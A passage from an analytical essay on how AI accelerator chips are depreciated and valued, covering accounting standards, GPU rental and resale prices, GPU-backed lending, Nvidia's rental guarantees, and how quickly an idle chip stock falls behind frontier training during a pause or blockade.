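Cooper also argues that wrong estimates eventually hurt the managers who make them. A company that assumes too long a life must later raise its depreciation or take a loss when it retires the equipment. Amazon's $920 million charge is an example, although Cooper notes that it doesn't prove the earlier estimates were wrong.

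This may not restrain companies much. The charge may come years after the profits it corrects, when the company is much bigger and the amount looks small. Cooper concedes that companies can also leave disposal losses out of the adjusted profits they present to investors.

### How long do companies really keep them?

Nvidia told Burry that its customers depreciate their chips over four to six years because they have seen how long the chips last and how busy they stay. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Both companies have an obvious interest in the outcome, but the physical evidence supports them, since most data-centre GPUs survive well past three years.

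Retirement dates also suggest that chips stay in use for a long time. *On GPU Depreciation*, from Ornn Compute, a firm that deals in computing power, quotes a calculation based on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In 2023, Azure retired its machines with K80, P100 and P40 GPUs, which Nvidia had launched between 2014 and 2016. It scheduled one V100 service to end in September 2025, about seven and a half years after that chip's launch.

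The calculation overstates how long a single machine lasted, because Azure didn't buy all its GPUs on launch day. A V100 that Azure installed two years after launch would have served for five and a half years, which is still about twice as long as Burry allows.

Those chips, though, date from a period when Nvidia released a new generation every 18 to 24 months. It now aims for one a year, and some analysts conclude that companies should write chips off in one to two years. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* is by an analyst who once took such worries more seriously but changed his mind after readers objected. A new chip lowers what older ones can earn without forcing anyone to scrap them. The size of the drop depends on how much better the new chip is and whether there are enough of them to meet demand. The consultancy theCUBE Research expects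 six-year schedules to shrink modestly, to about five years.

Some of the disagreement is about when a chip counts as obsolete. According to Fortune (2026), the investment manager Chris Brightman also thinks chips' real lives are much shorter than five or six years. The article defines an asset as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its costs, including the cost of buying it. That is a sensible test of whether the chip was worth buying, but not of when to switch it off, because the owner has already spent the purchase price. A chip that earns $3,000 a year and costs $1,000 a year to run is worth keeping, even if its owner records $6,667 a year in depreciation and reports a loss.

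Bitcoin mining is the critics' best precedent. According to DSHR's Blog (2025), early mining GPUs stopped producing bitcoin after about five quarters, and recent machines with chips built only for mining last about four years. Their output falls quickly from the start, so straight-line depreciation over five years overvalues them for most of their lives. The follow-up post *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026) again suggests that the same mismatch applies to AI hardware.

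The comparison with bitcoin mining is only partly fair. Miners compete for a fixed supply of new bitcoin, so every new machine reduces what the old ones produce. An old AI chip can process as many requests as before when a rival installs a better one. Its owner may have to charge less, but total demand can also grow, and so far it has.

### Does a longer schedule subsidise the big companies?

Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, assumes an even shorter life of one to three years. His main concern is competition. His example is Microsoft, which he says spends about $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure. If half of that buys computing hardware that lasts three years, the hardware costs about $13 billion a year. Microsoft spreads the cost over six years, so it reports only about $6.5 billion a year. Kshirsagar argues that this difference lets Microsoft supply OpenAI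 cheaply, which in turn lets OpenAI underprice its rivals. By the time the higher costs appear, three to six years later, customers have built their systems around the incumbents and find it hard to leave.

The argument is weakest where it uses the word "subsidy", because a depreciation schedule brings in no money. Microsoft pays for its chips when it buys them, however long it assumes they will last, and a company that sells below its real costs uses up its cash just as fast under either schedule. The accounts could still help indirectly, because investors who believe the reported profits may provide capital on better terms, as Kshirsagar says, and managers may set prices using reported costs.

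But this works only as long as investors don't adjust for depreciation themselves, and some do. Kshirsagar mentions that Barclays was cutting its earnings forecasts for AI companies by up to 10% to allow for more realistic depreciation.

His argument about timing is stronger. If Microsoft spent $40 billion on such hardware every year, the annual charge would reach $40 billion in the third year under a three-year schedule and in the sixth under a six-year schedule. From the sixth year on, the charges would be identical. If spending kept growing, the charge under the three-year schedule would always be higher.

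### Four values for the same chip

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, thinks both sides are mixing up several questions. He argues that old chips can still work even if the company hasn't spread their cost properly, and that the investment may not have earned enough even if the chips work and their cost was spread properly. He separates four ways of valuing a chip.

Historical cost is what the company paid for a chip, and book value is what remains of that cost after depreciation. Auditors can easily check the historical cost, but neither figure measures what the chip is worth today. A company that bought during a shortage records a higher cost than one that bought the same chip a year later.

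Value in use is the present value of the cash a chip will help its owner earn. Rajgopal considers this the right basis for deciding whether to keep a chip running. But only the company can estimate it, and managers tend to be optimistic. It is also hard to tell how much of Meta's advertising income comes from one chip rather than from the software, data and engineers around it.

Exit value is what a buyer would pay for a chip. Outsiders can use it as a check without relying on management's word, but few used AI chips are sold, and prices swing as the market moves between shortage and glut. A chip can also be worth far more to its owner than to anyone else. Meta uses many of its chips to rank advertisements and doesn't rent computing power to outsiders, so resale prices are only a cross-check on what its chips are worth to the company.

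Replacement value is the cost today of buying the same amount of useful work. If a new $40,000 chip does four times the work of a three-year-old one, the old chip's replacement value is about $10,000, even though it may have a book value of $20,000 and run perfectly. This figure comes closest to measuring obsolescence, but it leaves out the cost of the new power supplies, cooling and buildings that a new chip may need.

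An interruption would make these values diverge. Replacement value would continue to fall if factories kept producing better chips, but it might rise if the chip supply failed. Value in use would depend on how much inference the owner had to run. Book value would fall on the same depreciation schedule in every case.

Rajgopal also discusses maintenance spending, Warren Buffett's term for what a company must spend to keep its competitive position and sales volume. For AI companies this can exceed depreciation, because rivals keep buying better chips. If an embargo or other interruption stopped everyone from upgrading, maintenance spending would drop sharply, perhaps to little more than the cost of repairs.

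### Why growth flatters the accounts

Even if six years is exactly right, straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount each year, can make a growing company look too profitable, because a chip probably earns more in its first year than in its sixth. US rules allow any systematic and rational method, including one that charges more at the start, according to National Law Review.

Sum-of-years-digits is a simple method of that kind. The company adds up the digits of the useful life (for six years, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21) and charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on. In general, for a chip with a life of N years,

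charge in year k = cost × (N − k + 1) / (1 + 2 + … + N)

The depreciation expense on our $40,000 chip is then $11,429 in its first year and $1,905 in its last. After three years its book value is $11,429, compared with $20,000 under the straight-line method.

For a company that buys the same number of chips every year, the lifespan it assumes for them eventually makes no difference to profit, because high charges on new chips balance low charges on old ones. A growing company always has more new chips than old ones, so the charges don't balance. The hyperscalers are growing very fast. Depreciation and amortisation at Amazon's cloud division rose from $2.8 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about 60% a year.

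The table below is for a hypothetical company whose purchases grow by 50% a year for at least six years and then stop. The company charges a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase and assumes no residual value. Each figure is a percentage of what the company spent in its last year of buying.

| | Straight-line, 6 years | Sum-of-years-digits, 6 years | Straight-line, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
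| Charge in the last year of buying | 46% | 60% | 70% |
| Charge one year later | 43% | 47% | 56% |
| Charge two years later | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| Charge three years later | 35% | 23% | 0% |
| Book value when buying stops | 163% | 121% | 89% |

During the boom, the company using straight-line depreciation reports about a quarter less depreciation than it would under sum-of-years-digits, with the same chips and six-year life. When it stops buying chips, its depreciation charges barely fall for two years. If the interruption also cuts its revenue, it has to report large charges for chips bought during the boom against a smaller income. It also starts the interruption with about a third more book value than it would have under sum-of-years-digits, and it may have to write that value off.

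Sum-of-years-digits depreciation, which charges more in the early years, is more accurate than straight-line depreciation only if a chip's earnings fall quickly enough. GPU rental prices rose in 2026, and straight-line depreciation better fits a chip that earns as much in its third year as in its first. The case for higher early charges is strongest when new chips are plentiful.

Cooper raises a related problem with US rules. International rules require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life, as an airline might do with the frame and engines of an aircraft, but US rules don't. For example, a $40,000 accelerator that lasts four years might be installed with $20,000 of racks and power equipment that lasts twelve. A company that depreciated them separately would charge $11,667 a year for the first four years, while one that put everything on a single six-year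 schedule would charge $10,000. Cooper doesn't think the companies' estimates of useful life are unreasonable, but he accepts that early charges for AI infrastructure may well be too low for this reason.

Under US rules, a company doesn't start depreciating equipment until it is placed in service, so the depreciation figures leave some equipment out. Meta had $50.5 billion of construction in progress at the end of 2025, nearly double the figure a year earlier. That total includes buildings as well as hardware, and none of it had yet reduced Meta's profits through depreciation.

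### What happens in the accounts when chips sit idle

Under paragraph 55 of IAS 16, the international standard on property and equipment, a company must keep depreciating an asset that becomes idle, unless it is already fully depreciated. However, if the company bases depreciation on usage, such as hours of operation, the charge can fall to zero while the equipment is idle. Hyperscalers generally use the straight-line method, so they would keep recording the same depreciation expense on an idle cluster each year.

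ASC 360, the main US standard on the subject, leads to the same result. A company may not treat temporarily idle equipment as abandoned, so it must keep depreciating it. If the company decides to abandon the equipment permanently, it shortens the remaining life and depreciates the rest of the cost over that shorter period. If it puts the equipment up for sale and meets the conditions for a prompt sale, it stops depreciating the equipment but must write it down if it expects to sell it for less than book value.

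Under US rules, chips that were still in boxes when the interruption began would stay in the accounts at full cost until the company placed them in service. The company would record no depreciation before then, even if newer designs surpassed them.

As a safeguard, a company has to test whether to write down its equipment when there are signs that it may not recover the book value, such as a steep fall in market prices or a major change in how it uses the equipment. A long halt to training would probably count as such a sign. Rajgopal explains that a US company adds up all the cash it expects from using and eventually selling the equipment, without discounting for time. It writes the equipment down to fair value, roughly what a buyer would pay, only if that sum is below book value.

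Write-downs can be sudden. Suppose a cluster has a book value of $20 million but would sell for $12 million. Its owner takes no write-down if it expects the cluster to bring in $21 million of cash over the coming years, but if that forecast falls to $19 million, it must take an $8 million loss at once.

International rules use discounted cash flows, so the loss tends to come earlier and may be smaller. If the discounted value of the cluster's future cash were $17 million, the owner would write off $3 million. The owner could reverse that loss later if the value recovered, but a US company that keeps using its equipment is not allowed to reverse a write-down, even if an interruption ends and demand for its chips returns.

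Whether a company writes down idle chips depends largely on which assets it tests together. It usually tests assets that earn cash jointly, and a large cloud company's group may include many busy data centres. Their income can cover the book value of an idle training cluster, so the company records no write-down. A small company that owns little except GPUs lacks that other income. So in a slump, the first big write-downs might come from companies like CoreWeave rather than from Microsoft, even if both owned the same chips in the same condition.

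A company might write down its chips only because it has lost customers, so a write-down is poor evidence that the chips have become useless. A buyer who got them cheaply could still train models on them.

A six-year depreciation schedule is poor evidence that chips remain fit for frontier training for all six years, because the useful life covers every kind of work the company plans to give them. If a company plans to use a chip for two years in a training cluster and then four years on inference, it would be right to depreciate the chip over six.

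Suppose a company switches off its $40,000 chips after two years and restarts them three years later. On a six-year depreciation schedule, each chip's book value falls from $26,667 to $6,667 while it is idle. The drop is the same whether the cause was a safety pause during which Nvidia released three better generations, leaving the chips far behind the frontier, or a blockade during which nobody could buy new chips, leaving them still among the best in the world.

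## What do rental, resale and loan markets say an old chip is worth?

The two idle chips just described have the same book value, but a buyer would pay very different prices for them. Rents and resale prices are better evidence of how useful an old chip still is than book value, because they respond to gluts and shortages. Rents have fallen by roughly 18% a year over the long run, but swings can hide that trend for a year or more. An H100, for example, cost more to rent in October 2026 than a year earlier. Prices for loose second-hand chips have fallen faster than rents. Lenders mostly lend against a customer's contract instead of the chip, which lets them avoid estimating what the chip is worth.

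### Reading depreciation from prices

Economic depreciation is the fall in what an asset can earn or sell for as it ages. Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff, two American economists, set out the standard way of measuring it in 1981. As Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, explain, the method infers depreciation from the prices of used assets, and the result combines wear with obsolescence. If P(s, t) is the price on date t of an asset that is s years old, the yearly rate is

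δ = 1 − P(s + 1, t) / P(s, t)

Both prices come from the same date. Comparing an H100's price this year with its price last year would mix the effect of age with everything else that changed in the market. Hulten and Wykoff also allowed for assets that owners had already scrapped, since those never show up in a used market and counting only the survivors would overstate the average value of assets that age.

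A working H100 from 2023 calculates as fast as one from 2025, so renters care much more about a chip's design than its age. The useful comparison is therefore between an older and a newer design on the same day. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* cites figures from the data firm Silicon Data showing that on 17 December 2025 an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35. The A100 reached customers about two and a half years before the H100, so the older design rented for about 16% less, compounded, for each year between them.

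Zhang and colleagues apply the method to AI models rather than chips. They find that a new frontier model's share of revenue on one large marketplace halves within twelve weeks. The chips that run it lose value far more slowly, because they can run whichever model comes next.

### When an old chip is worth switching off

What a buyer should pay for a chip depends on what it will earn after running costs:

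P = Σ (Rₖ − c) / (1 + r)ᵏ

Here Rₖ is the rent in year k, c is the yearly running cost, r is the return the buyer wants, and the sum runs over the years the chip stays in service. The purchase price doesn't appear in the formula, so the owner should keep the chip on as long as its rent exceeds its running cost.

A100 rents fell by about 18% a year over the chip's first six years, to about 30% of the starting rent. Running an A100 costs around $0.40 an hour, so at the December 2025 rent of $1.35 an hour, the owner earned about $0.95 an hour after running costs. If rents keep falling at 18% a year and running costs stay the same, that margin will reach zero after about six more years, at the end of 2031, when the oldest A100s will be more than eleven years old. If a glut made rents fall by 35% a year, the margin would reach zero in less than three years.

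Because the running cost stays the same, the margin falls faster than the rent. In the first year of this example, the rent falls by 18% and the margin by 26%, from 95 cents to 71. This is one reason to expect resale prices to fall faster than rents.

The V100, the generation before the A100, is close to the end of this process. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a "DumpsterCluster" from 128 second-hand V100s and used processors, memory and motherboards, and served language models on it for a year. By March 2026, a V100 cost about $60 in bulk, and the whole cluster about $22,000. At full power, the 128 chips alone would use about $34,000 of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is more than the price of the cluster.

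The paper's throughput figures imply that all 128 chips together produce about 1,500 tokens a second on a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with about 19,000 from eight H100s. Cao and colleagues conclude that such a cluster makes economic sense only where electricity is cheap.

### H100 rents since 2023

The best figures for the H100 are in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on monthly surveys of more than 100 buyers, sellers and other market participants. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that also arranges some rentals. The figures for the peak come from Princeton CITP and from Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026). Barkr sells valuations to lenders. The latest figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

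| Date | H100 rent per hour | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | $8 or more | Peak rate |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data's index |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of transactions at specialist GPU clouds |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised prices |

The last two rows are for the same month and differ by 79 cents, so it's risky to compare figures from different rows. The fall from $8 to $1.70 is probably exaggerated, because a customer who commits for a year usually pays less than one who rents by the hour. The two one-year figures are comparable and show a rise of 38% in five months.

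Most observers expected H100 rents to fall once Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, arrived in volume with a much lower cost per calculation. SemiAnalysis gives two main reasons why they rose instead. First, demand jumped as people began using AI agents and freely downloadable models much more. Second, memory prices soared, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or dropped planned clusters, so less new capacity reached the market.

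By March, some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same hourly rate they had signed two or three years earlier, so those owners' chips had lost no earning power. Age still reduced what a chip could earn, but the shortage had pushed up rents for every generation, and for these H100s the increase cancelled out the loss from ageing.

It also doesn't mean that rents can keep rising. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of AI tokens plunged in 2026 while the cost of renting GPUs rose. A company that rents chips to sell tokens can survive this for a while if its software gets more tokens out of each chip. Otherwise, it will eventually have to rent fewer chips or pay less for them.

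### What used chips sell for

Cao and colleagues also tracked second-hand prices on eBay. A V100 with 16 GB of memory launched at $10,000 in May 2018 and cost $60 by March 2026, a fall of 99.4%, or an average of about 48% a year. An A100 with 40 GB launched at $12,000 in May 2020 and cost $1,900 by then, a fall of 84.2%, or about 27% a year.

They fitted a curve to each chip's prices:

P(t) = P₀ × exp(−(t/τ)^β)

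P₀ is the launch price, t is the age in months, τ sets how quickly the price falls and β sets whether the fall speeds up. For the A100, τ is 61.7 and β is 4.66. Since β is above 1 for both chips, the paper concludes that GPUs lose value faster as they age.

The curves are weak evidence for this, though it may be true. The paper has no used prices from either chip's first three years or so, when big cloud companies were still using the chips and hardly any were for sale. Extending the A100 curve by a year gives a price of about $280 in March 2027, a drop of 86% in twelve months. That is hard to believe, because A100s were still renting for more than a dollar an hour at the end of 2025.

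Barkr reports very different prices for the same market, with A100s selling for $10,000 to $15,000 in early 2026 and H100s for $25,000 to $30,000. Its index of resale prices, which compares each model only with itself, was 18% higher in March 2026 than in July 2024.

The prices differ partly because they are for different versions of the chip. The 40 GB A100 is the smaller version, and elsewhere in the same paper Cao and colleagues use a price of $5,800 for an A100, probably the 80 GB one. Barkr finds that memory predicts resale prices better than raw computing power does. It combines its own transaction data with public listings, where sellers ask for more than they get. It also has a commercial interest in lenders seeing GPUs as good collateral.

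I expect a used chip's price to follow the rent that buyers think it will earn. Barkr argues that resale prices and rents no longer move together, since its resale index hit a record while rents were 60% to 70% below their peak. But Barkr's data fit my expectation better than Barkr suggests, because the index's largest monthly rise, 7.65%, came in March 2026, just as H100 rents were rising sharply.

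### Why a chip can rent well and resell badly

At the December 2025 rent, an A100 that was busy all year would net about $8,300 after running costs. Even if the 40 GB version rented for only half as much, it would net about $2,400, more than the $1,900 it would have cost on eBay. If used chips really pay for themselves in under a year, it is odd that buyers haven't bought them all.

The likely explanation is that the rent pays for much more than the chip. A tenant gets a working machine with a network, cooling, electricity and support, while someone who buys a loose A100 gets only the card. In the DumpsterCluster, the GPUs accounted for only about a third of the cost, even though everything else was second-hand. According to Barkr, complete eight-GPU servers sell about four times as fast as single cards, whose buyers have to find a compatible server.

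Space with enough power is even harder to find. Barkr treats an H100 in a running data centre with a long-term electricity contract as a different asset from the same H100 in a warehouse. It warns that valuing the chip alone undervalues the installed one and overvalues the stored one. This matters in an interruption because an owner who unplugs and stores chips moves them from the first group to the second.

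Buyers also can't easily tell how heavily a used chip has been run. Cao and colleagues stress-tested their used chips, rejected the bad ones and kept 10% extra as spares. A big cloud company can do this cheaply, but it already has its own chips, so it has less need for used ones.

### Is there a deep second-hand market?

Nvidia defended long chip lives by saying that old training chips move on to inference and then to other work. Kshirsagar doubts this in *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025), replying that it works only if there are enough buyers, new chips don't arrive faster than those buyers can take the old ones, and rental prices hold up.

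He points out that Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, far more than buyers of older chips could take. Most businesses rent AI services and have nowhere to put a used H100. The companies that could house one are largely the ones that would be selling. He compares the effect of new chips to Tesla's price cuts, after which used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value a year.

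His evidence from rents has not held up. He took the December 2025 prices as proof that H100s and A100s had fallen to running costs plus a small margin, but an A100 at $1.35 was renting for more than three times its running cost. He also expected that once Blackwell chips were common, H100s would be uneconomic at any rent in data centres short of power. Blackwell chips have since become common, but H100 rents have risen.

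But Kshirsagar's point about power is stronger than this suggests, because an owner might replace a chip that is still profitable to free power for a newer one. An H100 with its share of the server needs about 1.3 kilowatts and a Blackwell B200 about 1.8, so the power for one B200 could run about 1.4 H100s. At October's rent of $2.74 an hour, those H100s would earn about $3.80. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that SemiAnalysis put B200 rents at $6.62 an hour in early December. A B200 costs about $75,000 as part of a full system, or $1.70 an hour over five years. That leaves about $4.90 an hour, more than the H100s would earn.

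Interest would cost perhaps another 40 cents an hour, and rents for both chips will probably fall. Still, an owner with no spare power might reasonably replace the H100s long before their rent stopped covering their running costs. The only buyers for the H100s would then be those with spare power, and they could bargain hard.

The 2026 rents therefore resolve the part of Kshirsagar's argument about rents, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if many owners tried to sell at once. This has not yet happened with H100s, and owners have no reason to do it during a shortage.

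### What lenders assume

Lenders have to consider what a chip will be worth in three or four years, but few claim to know. Barkr quotes Bob Curley, the head of Bridge Bank, as telling the data firm PitchBook, "I don't think anyone really knows the economic shelf life."

Loans against GPUs usually run for three to five years, according to Barkr, with larger repayments at the start so that the debt shrinks faster than the chips' value. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) reports that lenders typically lend 70% to 80% of the hardware's value. Lenders usually also want a five-year contract under which a hyperscaler pays for the chips whether or not it uses them.

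Suppose a lender advances $30,000 on a $40,000 chip, and the borrower repays $6,000 a year for five years. After one year the borrower owes $24,000. Barkr estimates that GPUs lose 30% to 40% of their list price in their first twelve months, so the chip is now worth $24,000 to $28,000. That is at most $4,000 more than the debt, down from $10,000 more at the start. If the price then levels off for a few years, as Barkr says it tends to, this margin grows with each payment. If the price keeps falling, the lender depends on the customer renting the chip to keep paying.

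Banks also check whether the chip's income covers the payments:

debt service coverage ratio = cash earned in a year / (interest + principal due that year)

Nishball and colleagues say lenders look for earnings, after running costs, of at least 1.3 times the debt payments. At 5.9% interest, the borrower in this example owes about $7,770 in the first year and so needs to earn about $10,100 after running costs, or $1.15 an hour. An H100 on a new one-year contract in October 2025, at $1.70 an hour with running costs of perhaps 60 cents, would have earned about $1.10, just short of that.

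Interest rates show that lenders put little weight on the chip itself. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan backed by a contract with Meta, when its unsecured bonds yielded about 10%. *How the GPU Became Collateral*, by the venture capital firm Wing, compares several CoreWeave loans secured on the same kind of chips. Their margins over the benchmark rate ranged from 2.25 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on who the customers were and the length of their contracts.

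The length of these loans is weak evidence of how long chips last, because a five-year loan mostly means that a creditworthy company has promised to pay for five years.

### Nvidia's guarantees

Nvidia has started to make such promises itself. Nishball and colleagues describe a scheme in which Nvidia commits for about six years to rent a cloud company's chips at agreed prices if nobody else will, in return for a share of any rent above those prices. In their example, the guaranteed price is $3.68 an hour in the first year and averages $2.36 over the six years. If a customer pays $6.75 in the first year, Nvidia takes 40% of the extra $3.07, or $1.23. If no customers appear, the cloud company roughly breaks even or makes a small loss, but its lender gets paid.

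These contracts imply a forecast of how fast rents will fall. If the guaranteed price drops by the same percentage each year, the two figures above give a drop of about 18% a year. The same article lists Nvidia's GB300 at a starting price of $6.75 for a one-year rental and a fixed price of about $4.00 for six years, which gives about 21%.

| Basis | Implied fall in rent per year |
|---|---|
| A100 rents over its first six years | 18% |
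| A100 compared with H100 in December 2025 | 16% |
| One-year and six-year GB300 prices, mid-2026 | 21% |
| Nvidia's guaranteed prices, as illustrated by Nishball and colleagues | 18% |

The last two figures come from the same analysts' model, so they are not independent. The GB300 figure may also be a little high, because customers expect a discount for committing to six years. Even so, the figures agree more closely than I expected, given how much people argue about this. If rent falls 18% a year, a chip still earns 55% of its original rent after three years and 30% after six. That doesn't fit well with Burry's estimate of two to three years, but it supports the case for recording more of a chip's cost as an expense in its early years.

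Nvidia's financing plan of August 2026 adds residual-value support of up to 25%. Such support covers what the hardware will sell for at the end of a loan or lease, not the rent it earns before then. On a $40,000 chip, support worth 25% of the price would be $10,000. How generous that is depends on which resale prices are used. Nvidia would have had to pay on the eBay A100, which was worth 16% of its launch price after six years, but would have paid nothing at Barkr's prices.

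Nvidia has also said that the A100's life may approach a decade. The running-cost arithmetic above makes this quite plausible. But Nvidia has a reason to say it, because lenders who expect chips to last longer will lend more, and borrowers will spend the money on Nvidia chips. *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 中财网, says Nvidia has committed to as much as $118 billion of guarantees for cloud customers.

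In March 2025, when Nvidia was trying to sell its new Blackwell chips, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, "you couldn't even give Hoppers away", SemiAnalysis reported at the time. Hopper is the older generation, which includes the H100. He was wrong, at least for the next year and a half.

The guarantees are better evidence than either statement, since Nvidia loses money if rents collapse. But they are weakest in a slump, when lenders would need them most, because many cloud companies would call on Nvidia at the same time, while its chip sales were falling.

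### Which way rents move in an interruption

Rents fell in 2024 and 2025 as new supply caught up with demand, and rose in early 2026 when supply fell behind. Late 2026 was a small test of what happens when chips suddenly become available. New US rules restricted renting advanced chips to Chinese customers, and some AI developers began renting out servers they didn't need, as The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports. SpaceX cut the rent on its Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11 as Anthropic handed some back, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply".

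The effect on rents was mixed. Contract rents for the B300 and GB300, Nvidia's newest chips in wide use, fell 10% in November, according to SemiAnalysis figures in 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%* (2026). But Ornn Compute saw only a one-time dip in the on-demand market. Its price for a B200 was $8.92 in early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier.

The head of one GPU cloud company guessed that the Chinese restrictions might free about 1 gigawatt of computing, Сизов reports. That could power roughly 480,000 GB300s, which do about as much work as 1.2 million H100s. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, a halt to all research and training at the five biggest developers could free up to four times as much. A broad safety pause would therefore probably lower rents more than the events of November did, particularly if factories kept delivering new chips. A halt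 to only the largest training runs might not change rents much.

Such a pause might reduce rents most for the biggest clusters. Elon Musk responded to the November figures by saying that rents were still rising steeply for large clusters with fast connections, but falling for clusters below about 5,000 chips with slower networks. His company SpaceX rents out computing power, so he has a stake in the matter. If he is right, part of the rent on a large cluster is a premium for being able to train on it. That premium would shrink or disappear when training stopped, and could return just as quickly when training resumed.

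If the supply of chips failed instead, rents for old chips would rise, as they did in early 2026 during a much milder shortage than a blockade would cause. A100s might then stay in use well into the 2030s if they didn't break. Between May and November 2026, B200 rents rose by 28% on the spot market but only 14% on two-year contracts, according to Silicon Data figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The smaller rise on longer contracts suggests that people don't expect today's shortage to last.

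In a slump, chip rents would fall and lenders would find out what the chips securing their loans are worth. During a short safety pause, a customer with a five-year contract has to keep paying even if its chips are idle, so the lender may hardly notice. If the customer goes bankrupt, the lender gets the chips and has to sell or rent them at the same time as every other lender in that position.

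## How fast does a fixed stock of chips fall behind for frontier training?

A cluster switched back on after two idle years can do almost as much training as before, because only a percent or two of its chips will have failed. But at the growth rate since 2020, the largest training runs become 25 times larger in two years, so a cluster that once matched the frontier can do only 4% of a frontier run. The gap in capability between the resulting models is much smaller. Chinese developers have used older or weaker chips to train models that are months behind the frontier, partly because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability.

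### Capacity and rank

The amount of arithmetic in a training run is

C = N × F × u × T

Here N is the number of chips, F is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, u is the share of that peak the chips reach, and T is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. At 40% of that peak, 100,000 H100s would do about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which the same 100,000 chips could match in about 145 days.

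Nothing in this formula depends on the date, so a stock loses capacity only as its chips fail.

The rank of a fixed stock of chips falls much faster. If the largest training runs grow by a factor of k each year, a cluster that could just manage the largest run at the start can do only a fraction k^(−t) of a frontier run after t years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts k at 5 since 2020, with a plausible range of 4 to 6.

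The old stock falls behind more slowly when compared with the new chips that the same money could buy or the same electricity could run. If new chips do P times as much per dollar or per watt each year, then after t years the old stock does P^(−t) as much as those new chips. Epoch AI estimates that P for performance per dollar averaged 1.49 between 2023 and 2025, with a range of 1.36 to 1.66. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that P for performance per watt was about 1.4, but that analysis predates Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

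| Years | Share of a frontier run, k = 4 | Share of a frontier run, k = 5 | Worth against new chips of equal cost, P = 1.49 | Worth against new chips of equal power, P = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% | 67% | 71% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 45% | 51% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 30% | 36% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 14% | 19% |

### Why training runs grow faster than chips improve

Rising spending accounts for most of the difference between k and P. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training rises 3.5-fold a year, and 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, close to its figure for k. If developers kept their budgets constant and just bought better chips, the largest run would grow only about 1.5-fold a year, and a three-year-old cluster could still do 30% of a frontier run instead of 0.8%. A slump that froze budgets without stopping chip development would have roughly this effect.

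Developers have also been training for longer, which helps explain why k is twice the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Pilz and colleagues found in the performance of leading clusters. According to Epoch AI, the length of frontier runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. That can't go on much longer, because a developer facing a run of more than about nine months would do better to start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, k would fall to about 3.6 unless developers added chips faster.

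Growth in the size of frontier training runs may already have slowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big developers have put a lot of their computing power into experiments on training methods, and that Grok 4, despite its size, didn't seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. But clusters have kept growing. The leading one had 200,000 chips in March 2025, and by November 2026 the largest known site, Colossus 2, had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If each of the earlier chips counts as one H100, capacity grew about 3.4-fold a year. Developers could therefore start much larger runs quickly.

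The owner of an old stock can also partly catch up by using more of it for the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went to the final training runs of released models. A developer that put everything into a single run could make it ten times as large, which at k = 5 makes up for about 17 months of falling behind. But it would have to give up most of the experiments that developers use to find out whether a big run will work.

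### With and without better chips

If chips keep improving during an interruption, the same money will buy 3.3 times as much performance after three years, so a rival could match an old cluster for 30% of its original price.

Growth in performance per dollar varied widely around the yearly average. It was only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, but performance per dollar then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. A stock of chips left idle for a year from mid-2024 would have lost about half its relative value, compared with very little for a year-long pause starting in early 2023.

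If every developer stops training, there is no frontier run to compare with, so k^(−t) doesn't apply. The comparison for an old cluster is then the largest run that anyone can start on the first day after the pause. The size of that run depends on how many new chips companies have installed during the pause.

If chips stop improving, P is 1 and, apart from wear, an old chip is worth as much as a new one of the same design. A rival can still pull ahead by buying more chips if factories keep making the existing designs. If the factories stop as well, an owner can expand only by taking over other owners' chips, and a cluster keeps its rank for as long as it works.

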